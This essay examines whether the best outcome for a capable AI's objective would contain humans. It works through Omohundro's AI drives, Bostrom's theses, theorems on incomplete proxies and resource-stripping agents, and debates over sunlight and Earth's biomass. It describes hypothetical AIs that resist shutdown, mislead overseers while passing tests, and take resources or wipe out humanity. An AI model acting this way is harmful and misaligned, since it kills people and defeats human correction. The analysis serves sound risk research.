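# Human survival and the global optimum of an AI's objective

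## The argument and the terms it needs

Some researchers expect very capable artificial intelligence to end human life even if nobody designs it to do harm. One of their arguments is that, for almost any goal, the possible world that best satisfies it has no people in it. A machine that could bring about such a world, and that always acted to serve its goal as well as possible, would then remove humanity as a side effect.

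*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, states the claim most plainly. The post argues that it is hard to write a reasonably short function whose maximum or minimum includes human civilisation. A function here is a rule that takes a description of the world and returns a number. Developers use functions to specify what an AI system should aim at. According to the post, any function they could practically use would give some strange and unwelcome worlds a better score than ours.

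Its example is a function that measures the probability that one particular glass is full of water. A person given this goal would fill the glass and perhaps check it later. But somebody might drink the water, or an earthquake might tip the glass over, and every precaution against such accidents adds a little to the probability. The plans that score near the top therefore involve taking over the galaxy, finding the spot that astronomical events are least likely to disturb, and building a megastructure there around the glass. Nothing in the function penalizes this. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the same problem, describes an agent that is 99.9% sure a cauldron is full. The agent can reach 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, so the more extreme plan scores higher.

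### Where the argument comes from

The idea predates the post. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. It would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal, and its own goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro acknowledged exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but set these "perverse" goals aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

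Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the risk that AI poses to human survival in a chapter for the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He later set out the steps of his argument for the economist Bryan Caplan, who answered them one by one (Caplan 2016). The best-known step is that a machine that maximises paperclips would have a reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because it could make more paperclips from their atoms.

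*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the philosophical version of the argument in two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not make an agent kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's example is a machine that calculates the digits of pi. It may cooperate with people while that yields the most digits, but it will turn on them once it expects more digits from destroying the human species. This example compares two courses of action, whereas the argument in *Most Functions* rests mainly on the best possible world by the AI's objective.

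Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fifth chapter, titled "Its Favorite Things" according to the online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5*, asks among other things what motive an AI would have for wiping people out. Another page of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, gives the general rule that keeping people happy, healthy and free is hardly ever the most efficient way to get anything else, so a machine that does it must care about them at least a little.

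### What an optimum is

An *objective* is a rule that scores outcomes, with higher scores being better. Engineers often work with errors or losses, where lower is better, but changing the sign converts one into the other. "Extrema" in the post's title covers both maxima and minima.

A *feasible outcome* is one that the system could bring about given physics, its resources and its starting point. A more capable system therefore has more feasible outcomes. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, also from the book's supplement, stresses this point about a *superintelligence*, a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would have options that no human or AI has ever had, some of them through technologies it invented.

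A *global optimum* is a feasible outcome such that no other feasible outcome scores higher on the objective. If *X* is the set of feasible outcomes and *U* is the objective, then an outcome *x*\* in *X* is a global optimum if *U*(*x*\*) ≥ *U*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. Several outcomes may tie. A *local optimum* is an outcome that no small change improves, though a very different outcome may score higher.

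Suppose five plans in a row have the scores 3, 5, 4, 1 and 9. A climber is a search procedure that compares a plan only with its immediate neighbours and moves if one of them is better. If it starts at the first plan, it moves to the 5 and stops, because the neighbours there score only 3 and 4. It never reaches the 9, because it would first have to move to the worse plans in between. The plan that scores 5 is a local optimum, and the plan that scores 9 is the global optimum. In *A theory on the absence of spurious optimality*, Josz, Ouyang and colleagues (2018) call a local optimum "spurious" if it is not also global, and they study functions that have no spurious optima.

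Where the climber ends up depends on where it starts. From any of the first three plans it ends at the 5, but from the fourth, which is between a 4 and a 9, it goes to the 9. The result also depends on how far ahead the climber can look. A procedure that could look three places ahead would get from the 5 to the 9 in a single move.

*Convergence* means that a process settles on a fixed point rather than drifting, cycling or stopping early. The climber converges on the 5, so a proof that a process converges doesn't show whether it finds the best outcome or only an acceptable one. Bostrom uses the word differently. His "instrumental convergence" is the idea that the same means are useful for many goals, and it doesn't require any process to settle.

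A *near-optimum* is an outcome whose score falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated margin. If the margin is 4 points, the plan that scores 5 is a near-optimum, but if it is 3, only the plan that scores 9 qualifies. The *supremum* is the lowest number that no achievable score exceeds. For the five plans it is 9, which one plan attains, but some goals can never be fully secured. If precautions raise the glass's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on without end, the supremum is 1 and no plan attains it.

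### Training a network and changing the world

Developers of today's AI systems choose a *training objective* rather than writing a goal into the machine. The training objective is the score they use to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input. That score is usually a *proxy*, a stand-in that captures only part of what people want. The trained system may then pursue one or more goals of its own, called the *learned objective*, which can differ from the training objective. *Most Functions* itself makes this distinction. It argues that a system trained on the glass function would pick up whatever values helped during training, and that those values might lead to quite different results in new surroundings. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, also expects a mismatch, according to its *Argument for AI x-risk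 from effective malign agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future).

The sentence "the optimum of the AI's objective contains no humans" is incomplete until somebody says which objective is meant. The developers' score might have a good optimum while the system's own goal has a terrible one, or the reverse.

The word "optimisation" is ambiguous in a similar way, because it can refer to training or to planning, which search different spaces. Training searches over settings of a network's parameters for the one with the best training score. A system that makes plans searches over courses of action and compares how the world would turn out under each. A network can be at the global optimum of its training objective and make no plans at all, as with a classifier that labels every training photograph correctly. A network whose training got stuck at a local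 optimum, well short of the best score, may still be a formidable planner. Whether training reaches a global or a local optimum therefore does not establish whether a system will be ruthless or modest in what it does to the world.

Much of the disagreement over chess robots comes from confusing these. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on the website of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that an optimisation algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers define for it. This seems right about an ordinary chess program, whose options are legal moves and don't include seizing another computer. But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal, and a robot of that kind could well have the option of seizing a computer. The phrase "play good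 chess" fits both machines. The robot's behaviour also depends a good deal on exactly what its objective scores. Omohundro pointed out that an objective that scores an internal count of games won would favour raising the count directly, without playing chess.

### What counts as survival

"Human survival" can mean that some humans exist, that the people now alive survive, or that people live well and freely. A thought experiment in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* shows that the first can be true without the other two. In it, an AI values human bodies because of an unusual taste for symmetry. The AI could do better than keeping the present population by cloning the most symmetrical person alive or engineering improved humans, and better still by storing them using fewer resources instead of letting them run around. That world would contain many humans, but the people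 now alive would not be among them and nobody would be free. Conversely, everyone now alive could die and a later generation could flourish.

Writers on the subject switch between these meanings. *Most Functions* refers to "human civilization", and a few hundred preserved specimens would not count as one. AI Impacts refers to outcomes as bad as human extinction, some of which could include living people. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, says that superintelligence will very probably "kill all of us and destroy the future" on the current course, which describes two separate losses. The choice of meaning affects how much must be proved, because it is easier to show that the best world for paperclips has no free and happy people in it than to show that it has no living humans.

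### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument has three premises:

1. The system acts as a maximiser of some objective.
2. The best feasible outcome for that objective contains no humans.
3. The system gets close enough to that outcome for humans to be lost.

If all of them hold, humans are lost. The objective in question is the system's own, which is to say the learned one.

A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option it expects to score highest on its objective, and premise 1 depends on the word "always". AI Impacts begins its version of the argument with a weaker property, goal-directedness, which means systematically making some states of the world likelier than others. It notes that horses are goal-directed in this weak sense without being zealots. Omohundro gets to a maximiser by relying on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it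 acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some objective. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and waste fuel. A machine that can rewrite itself would have reason to look for such flaws and repair them when doing so is worth the resources it takes. In the limit, these repairs produce a maximiser.

Premise 1 also needs a goal that is never finished. A commenter on *Most Functions* pointed out that the goal of filling a glass with water is achieved once the glass is full. The author agreed, except for a machine that maximises the probability of success or the closeness to an exact water level. The author added that nobody seems to know how to build powerful AI that satisfies goals without maximising anything.

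Premise 2 concerns the objective and the range of feasible outcomes, so it can be true of a machine that never comes close to its optimum. It requires a best feasible outcome to exist or, if none does, every outcome close enough to the supremum to lack humans. The objective must give people either zero weight, which is *indifference* in the strict sense, or too little weight to make up for what keeping them takes away from the rest of the objective. Keeping people must also take something away, whether because they use atoms or space or because they might interfere. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows that a very intelligent system could have such an objective, but it does not establish all these conditions. According to a footnote, the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what is easy to build. Concluding that an actual machine would have such an objective requires a further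 claim about which objectives training tends to produce.

Premise 3 requires that the system be capable enough and that people fail to stop it. AI Impacts describes a fast route, in which a system designs technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity, and a slow one, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources until they control the future. For both routes, it assumes that nobody makes a special effort at prevention, because it is trying to find out whether such an effort is worth making.

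The premise also needs a link between score and survival. If everyone lives under the first four of the five plans and no one lives under the fifth, Premise 2 is true, but a climber that settles on the second plan, which scores 5, harms nobody. If the second plan is deadly too, the same climber stops in the same place, still 4 points short of the best score, and everyone dies. What counts as "close enough" therefore depends on the scores at which people die. After *Most Functions* appeared, its author conceded in a comment that the danger need not lie at the global maximum or even near it.

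## What the optimum does to humans when the objective ignores them

Premise 2 is easiest to defend for an objective that gives people exactly zero weight. The usual argument is that an optimiser rarely leaves alone the things its objective omits. This is a reply to the objection that a paperclip maximiser might be harmless, since it gains nothing from a death as such and has enough room in space to build its factories elsewhere.

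### Russell's remark

A much-quoted version of this reply comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He was responding to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk on the website Edge. Lanier had argued that the fear of machines taking over is a kind of religious myth, and that the real danger is devices that can do physical harm, whoever or whatever directs them. Russell answered that the main concern is machines that make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means how well the expected outcome scores on an objective that a human designer has presumably specified.

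In a passage reprinted by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Russell imagines a system that optimises a function of *n* variables while its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. He wrote that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution "may be highly undesirable". In another piece for Edge, he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. An algorithm can maximise its objective very well and still choose something that any ordinary person would find stupid, because the objective is wrong.

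Russell was right to write "often" and "may", because a variable missing from the objective goes to an extreme only if it affects the score indirectly. Suppose a controller runs the radiators in a house, its score depends only on the temperature of one bedroom, and the boiler has a fixed output. The best score comes from opening the bedroom radiator fully and sending any spare hot water to the room below, which becomes very hot and warms the bedroom through the floor. The kitchen at the far end of the house gets no heat and becomes as cold as the weather allows. A garden shed with its own electric heater stays as it was, because its temperature doesn't affect the bedroom. An argument from Russell's remark to human extinction has to show that people, like the kitchen, draw on a supply the AI could use for something else.

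The remark also looks weaker if the objective is an ordinary target rather than a maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a LessWrong post, considers an AI that runs a widget factory. The AI benefits from more control over the world if its objective is to make as many widgets as it can, or a very unusual number such as 10,000, but if its objective is to make 15, it could apparently do its job and leave everything else alone.

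The post argues that the problem returns once chance enters. Let *v* be the number of widgets and let the score be −(*v* − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. The expected score is then

−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²,

where E[*v*] is the average output and Var(*v*) is its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates. Competent management brings the second term to zero. The first reaches zero only if output never varies at all. A factory that makes 14 widgets on half its days and 16 on the other half averages 15 but has an expected score of −1. If the AI reduces the errors to one day of 14 and one day of 16 in every hundred, the score rises to −0.02. Going further might mean building spare capacity, taking over the supply chain and removing people who could interfere. The ordinary target hides a second, extreme one, which is a variance of zero. As with the glass of water, the last improvements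 are worth almost nothing, so only a maximiser that counts no cost for its efforts, and that has such drastic options, would pursue them.

### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the idea behind Russell's remark into a theorem. In its model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), each measuring one attribute that people care about. Their utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and increases with each attribute.

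Physics and scarcity limit which states are possible. The model represents these limits as a constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute. Increasing one attribute therefore leaves less room for the others. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum value, *b*ᵢ.

People cannot write down everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The proxy increases with each attribute it covers. In the model, the robot pursues exactly the proxy its designers specify. It starts from the present state and changes the world continuously, without breaking the constraint.

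The model also assumes what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call complete optimisation, meaning that the proxy score approaches its supremum or, if it has no upper bound, grows without limit. Where a steady approach is impossible, the score need only keep returning arbitrarily close to the supremum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not derive this assumption from any fact about how machines learn or plan, and it already includes premise 1 and much of premise 3.

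By Theorem 1, if a robot's changes to the world converge on some final state *s*\*, then every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some ignored attribute *k* is above its floor in the final state *s*\*. Lowering *k* by a small amount ε frees some room under the constraint, because *C* rises with every attribute. That room allows a small increase δ in an attribute *j* that the proxy covers. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, since the proxy counts the gain in *j* but not the loss in *k*. But a robot that optimises completely and settles on *s*\* must have reached the highest possible score there, so *k* cannot have been above its floor.

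The swap argument depends on complete optimisation, because a swap that improves the final state is a contradiction only if that state is already optimal. A robot that stops early also converges, but to a state that a swap could still improve, so the ignored attributes may be well above their minimum values.

Theorem 1 also requires the robot to converge on a final state. Suppose two attributes share 2 units of resources. The ignored attribute uses 1 unit per point. Each extra point of the scored attribute uses less than the last, so its total use approaches 1 unit without ever reaching it. The robot can then raise its score forever while the ignored attribute stays at 1. It meets the requirement of complete optimisation but never settles on a final state, so Theorem 1 does not apply. Paperclips don't behave like this, because the millionth takes about as much metal as the first. For goals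 such as proving theorems or enjoying some internal state, the relation between resources and score is less obvious.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that convergence alone doesn't make the final state bad. Under the theorem, the ignored attributes end up at their minimum values, but how much people mind depends on what those minimums are and what people get in exchange.

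### An example with four attributes

The paper's example is a service that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

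Let the service begin with a simple chronological feed that is good for diversity and well-being (7 each) and poor for revenue and engagement (1 each). The squares add up to exactly 100. Let zero be the floor for every attribute. The squares make some such floor necessary, because −3 would use up as much room as 3 and the constraint would no longer rise with every attribute. If the robot raises revenue and engagement together and takes the room equally from diversity and well-being, the world passes through these states:

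| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot makes people better off for the first half of the run, and anyone who judged it on that record would call it a success. True utility peaks at 20, the highest value possible under this constraint, and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

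Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with sensitivity, the utility people gain per unit of room that an attribute uses. Here it is 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so scarce attributes have high sensitivity. At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so people gain seven times as much utility as they lose when a little room moves from diversity to revenue. When all four attributes stand at 5, their sensitivities are equal and no trade helps. Every trade after that reduces people's utility, and the proxy has no term that reflects the loss.

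Between the last two rows, the proxy score rises by only 1%, from 14 to 14.14, but diversity and well-being both fall from 1 to 0. A robot that stopped at 99% of the best score would have left both at 1.

The final utility is 14.14, not much below the starting state's 16, although two of the four things people valued are gone. It stays this high because the formula adds the attributes, so a lot of revenue can make up for a ruined community. If utility were the product of the four attributes, the same final state would score zero.

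### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 states when the outcome must be bad as well as lopsided. For any level of utility *u*, however low, it gives two conditions under which a robot that completely optimises any incomplete proxy will bring people's utility down to *u* or below.

The first condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that satisfy the constraint and give people at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. The attribute that grew forever on limited total resources breaks this condition, because it could rise without end while people lost nothing. The second condition is that at least one ignored attribute has a minimum low enough that things can become sufficiently bad before the attribute reaches it.

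The proof reuses the swap. The set of states that people would rate at *u* or better is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If an ignored attribute is still above its floor in that state, the robot can lower it and raise a scored attribute, which gives a higher proxy score than any state rated *u* or better. A robot that optimises completely must eventually exceed the highest score among the acceptable states, so it must leave them behind. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, a robot could optimise some proxy completely while people's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

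Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the compactness condition in many cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to the constraint, if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows, and if each added unit of an attribute uses up at least some fixed minimum of what the constraint allows. Many ordinary goods roughly meet these conditions. They present the recommendation service as a case of Theorem 2, but it fits imperfectly because the squares prevent any attribute from going below −10, so utility there can never fall below −20, let alone without limit.

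Human survival also has a hard floor, since the number of living people can't fall below zero. The proof still applies if people would rate every world without people below *u*. In that case, the acceptable state with the highest proxy score has someone alive in it, so the number of people is above its floor and the swap works. The robot therefore ends in a world that people would rate below *u*. This doesn't prove that the world is empty, because an unacceptable world can still have people in it. That stronger conclusion requires Theorem 1 and its convergence condition.

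The paper also describes remedies, each of which removes an assumption. If the robot can hold every ignored attribute at its present value, a suitable proxy never misleads it. If people can revise the proxy or switch the robot off as they watch the results, they can stop the recommendation service when all four attributes reach 5. The second remedy works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, wastes nothing along the way and doesn't obstruct them. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, would fail the last requirement.

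### Regions and cheap lunches

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put everything into one constraint, so they assume from the start that people compete with the robot's goal. Some critics deny this. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to test that claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Yudkowsky is associated.

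Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. An agent holds a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology. At each step it divides the pool among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool.

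The agent's objective is the sum of a separate score for each region, and it counts only the final state. The agent always follows a strategy with the highest possible total. Such a strategy exists because Benson-Tilsen and Soares make all their sets finite. People live in one region, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in a region that produces new resources at some point and never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in. It may need resources to start. The paper's example is solar panels, which take a good deal of energy to make but later return it. A *free lunch* needs no resources at the start.

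The main theorem gives conditions under which every optimal strategy takes resources from the human region. Suppose the best total the agent can get in all the other regions, without drawing anything from the human one, is 100. Suppose also that the human region offers a cheap lunch, that the agent can supply the resources needed to start it without disturbing its plans elsewhere, and that the extra resources would make a total of 101 possible in the other regions. Because the agent is indifferent to the human region, that region adds the same constant to both totals, so no strategy that takes nothing from it can be optimal.

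This answers Tipler's argument from abundance, at least for an agent of this kind. Plentiful resources elsewhere might make the first total a trillion instead of 100, but a trillion and one is still more than a trillion. Anyone arguing that the agent would leave people alone has to show that collecting Earth's resources would use up more than the agent gains, or that the agent has no use for any more.

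The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in the human region. Installing a single solar panel in an empty desert would be enough. The theorem doesn't show how much the agent takes or whether anybody could live in the region afterwards.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give an example called the Bit Universe. Its regions are rows of cells, all the same length, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The agent's objective counts the 1s, weighted by region, and the human region has a weight of zero.

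Suppose the human region has four usable cells and two marked X, and another region has six cells that all contain 0 and count at full weight. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to burn three of the 0s to turn the other three into 1s, and it scores 3. If it burns all four usable human cells, it can turn four 0s into 1s, then burn one of the remaining two to change the other, and it scores 5. The paper proves more generally that if the other regions start with at least as many 0s as one region has cells, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the human region or all but one.

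In the Bit Universe, the agent does strip the human region almost bare, because the rules favour doing so. Every cell yields the same amount of energy, however few are left, and burning one carries no penalty. There is always another 0 to convert, and because only the final state counts, the time spent on the last cells doesn't matter. Nobody in the region can resist.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several limits of their model. Their agent is more or less omniscient, and its choices may be a poor guide to which strategies a real algorithm would find. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to represent. They argue that a system which only approximates such an agent would still very probably strip resources from the same regions if it could work out how. This claim seems reasonable, but it doesn't specify how good the approximation has to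 be.

### The Sun and the biosphere

The physical version of the argument depends on whether a superintelligence could gain more resources from Earth than it used to extract them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that it could not. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores an average of about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. People already extract a surplus from both with much weaker technology.

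In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI can harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth, so the Sun's much larger supply is no reason to leave Earth alone. The AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere if it contains more energy than it takes to extract. Soares adds that a little extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, letting it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

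The boost would be very small. Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so the figure of 10⁸ joules per square metre gives a total of about 1.5 × 10²² joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would therefore take only about 40 microseconds to collect as much energy as the chemical energy in all life on land. This energy would matter more to an AI that had not yet left Earth.

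The AI could also end the biosphere without burning it, by taking its sunlight. A Dyson shell is a set of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures its output. If the AI built one between the Sun and Earth, the planet would receive at best the shell's waste heat, as infrared radiation that plants can't live on, and the surface would freeze.

An AI could avoid this by leaving a gap in the shell. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates how much of the Sun's output the AI would give up. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres on a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. The disc covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, or one part in 2.2 billion, so a gap that lets Earth's sunlight through would lose the AI that fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking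 Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18. He writes that Arnault would refuse, even though the sum is trivial to him.

The comparison shows that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it away, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no reason to. Rich people do give away far more than $77 when they care about the cause, and Yudkowsky's claim is about superintelligences that "don't care about you", a condition which a commenter quotes on the LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*.

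The figure also depends on what the AI does with the Sun. *On Eating the Sun*, another forum post, treats the Sun as mass and energy for making computers, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. If the AI took the Sun apart, a gap in a shell would no longer keep Earth lit and warm. To keep humans alive, the AI would have to either leave the Sun intact, which might mean giving up a lot of mass and energy, or light and warm Earth artificially, which would again take few resources.

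The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares's post in a comment. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, a range that includes the share lost by leaving a gap in the shell. He thought keeping Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth would delay the AI by something like a month, which would hardly reduce the resources it could eventually reach. He also thought runaway industry was more likely to wreck the climate than a Dyson shell was to freeze the planet. With so little at stake, he argued, even the slightest preference about people, in either direction, would outweigh the gain in resources.

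Soares answered that the post was only about an AI that is utterly indifferent, and Christiano's numbers don't refute that claim. A maximiser that gives people no weight will kill them for a trillionth of its resources, provided that is a net gain. But the numbers do show how much people's survival depends on whether that weight is exactly zero.

Soares's second argument doesn't depend on energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to destroy humanity than to watch everyone forever or secure all its infrastructure against whatever they might build. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He took the danger more seriously for weaker AIs, for which killing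 most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, and for AIs fighting one another, where a lead of a few days could decide who gets what.

The argument from rivals is therefore strongest early on, when an AI can't yet easily guard against people. But at that stage it may also still need human workers and factories, which would give it a reason to trade with people.

### From the minimum to extinction

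This implies that an indifferent AI's best outcome has no humans in it only if two further conditions hold. The models assume that both do.

One condition is that removing each remaining person, including the last, allows some further gain. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this follows from a constraint that rises with every attribute, so lowering an attribute always frees some room. The amount freed may shrink as the attribute falls. In the recommendation service, cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of room, while cutting it from 1 to 0 frees only 1. The optimum is still at zero diversity because even that last unit allows a further gain.

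Removing people takes effort, however, and the model has no separate term for it. Suppose an AI could clear three settlements. Clearing the first would yield 10 units of resources and use 1, clearing the second would yield 5 and use 1, and clearing the third, deep underground, would yield 2 and use 3. A maximiser that is indifferent to people would clear the first two and leave the third. Its global optimum would contain a few humans, although nearly everyone would be dead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do allow for the resources used, since a plan that loses resources overall is not a "cheap lunch". Their main theorem therefore can't guarantee that the agent clears the third settlement.

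The best answer to this is that an AI need not clear settlements one at a time. If it takes the sunlight or dismantles the planet for material, the people underground die with everyone else, with no extra effort from the AI. They would survive only if they had their own source of energy and the AI had no use for the rock around them. Soares's argument from rivals helps little here, because a few hundred people in a bunker could not build a superintelligence. An indifferent AI might still remove them if that took fewer resources than monitoring them.

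If sparing the last people did not lower the objective's score at all, some of the best outcomes would include them and others would not. A weaker theorem in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper covers a similar situation. When a cheap lunch is available in some region but the agent has no use for the resources it yields, they prove only that at least one optimal strategy takes it. Other optimal strategies may leave the region alone.

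The other assumption is that the objective puts exactly zero weight on people, and neither model gives a reason to expect this of a real system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their main theorem to an agent that cares a little about the human region, but the conclusion then holds only if the agent gains more from using that region's resources elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region by taking them.

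## Whether humans could be the best means to another goal

An AI that doesn't value people for their own sake might still keep them for something they provide, as a farmer who doesn't care about hens keeps them for their eggs. If people were the best source of whatever the objective rewards, its global optimum would contain them even though the objective doesn't mention them. Proposals for what people might provide include knowledge, beauty, simplicity and labour.

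### Curiosity as a safeguard

In The Hindu's interview *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that being smarter than people would not make machines want to exterminate them, just as people don't want to exterminate frogs. As long as the machines don't understand life and civilisation, he said, "they will be super interested in us and their origins". He called this motive artificial curiosity.

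Schmidhuber expected AIs to lose interest in humans in the long run, care much more about one another, and leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than reaches Earth. *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024) describes a pair of neural networks he devised in 1990 that suggests why their interest would fade. One network learns to predict the consequences of the other's outputs, while the other learns to produce outputs whose consequences the first still predicts badly. An AI with this kind of curiosity would lose interest in people once it could predict them. People's safety would then depend on the AIs moving away, but by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, an indifferent maximiser has a reason to take Earth's resources too if doing so yields a surplus.

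Curiosity is part of Elon Musk's plan for his company xAI. At its launch in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). His reason, which Fortune (2023) quoted that November, was that "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity".

Musk gave a longer version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that an AI would need variety as well as quantity. He said that eliminating humanity would gain it a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and lose the information associated with humanity.

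This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks, because an objective can reward variety. Suppose an AI divides its resources among many kinds of thing, and its score is the sum of the square roots of the amounts each kind receives. The score is highest when every kind receives the same amount. If humans were one of a million kinds, they would get a millionth of the Sun's output, which is about two thousand times what reaches Earth. But Patel pointed out that the AI could also make a million varieties of robot, and a superintelligence could presumably invent far more. With ten trillion kinds, humans would get less than the sunlight Earth receives now. For humans to survive, the objective would also have to count living people as a separate kind and not accept a detailed record of them instead.

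Musk offered only probabilities, and he did not expect people to control such an AI. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to remember to expand human consciousness. That instruction directly concerns people, so an AI that followed it would have a reason besides curiosity to preserve them.

Patel also questioned whether training would produce a general love of truth. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so people can be rigorous about physics without having good aims. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket blows up. But a test flight shows only whether the rocket works, and an AI could get a perfect score on such tests while misleading people about what it had done. A training objective that rewards correct physics therefore need not produce a learned objective that values truth everywhere.

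### The symmetry example

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to both men in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They attribute a slightly different hope to Schmidhuber, that an AI that values simplicity would love humans for being good simplifiers. To avoid the warm associations of words like "truth" and "beauty", they consider an AI whose objective is symmetry. Someone might hope that this AI would keep people around because human bodies are symmetrical and people make car wheels, which are even more symmetrical.

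Their first answer is that the atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and the atoms in a city could form factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently. The best outcome then contains no humans, so humanity does not survive even in the weakest sense, which requires only that some humans exist.

The reasoning applies to any objective that isn't about people. A person belongs in the optimum only if no other use of the same matter and energy would score higher, and a more capable AI has more uses to choose from. This doesn't prove that a better use exists for every objective. But humans evolved under quite different pressures, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that they happen to be the best possible arrangement of matter for producing truth or symmetry.

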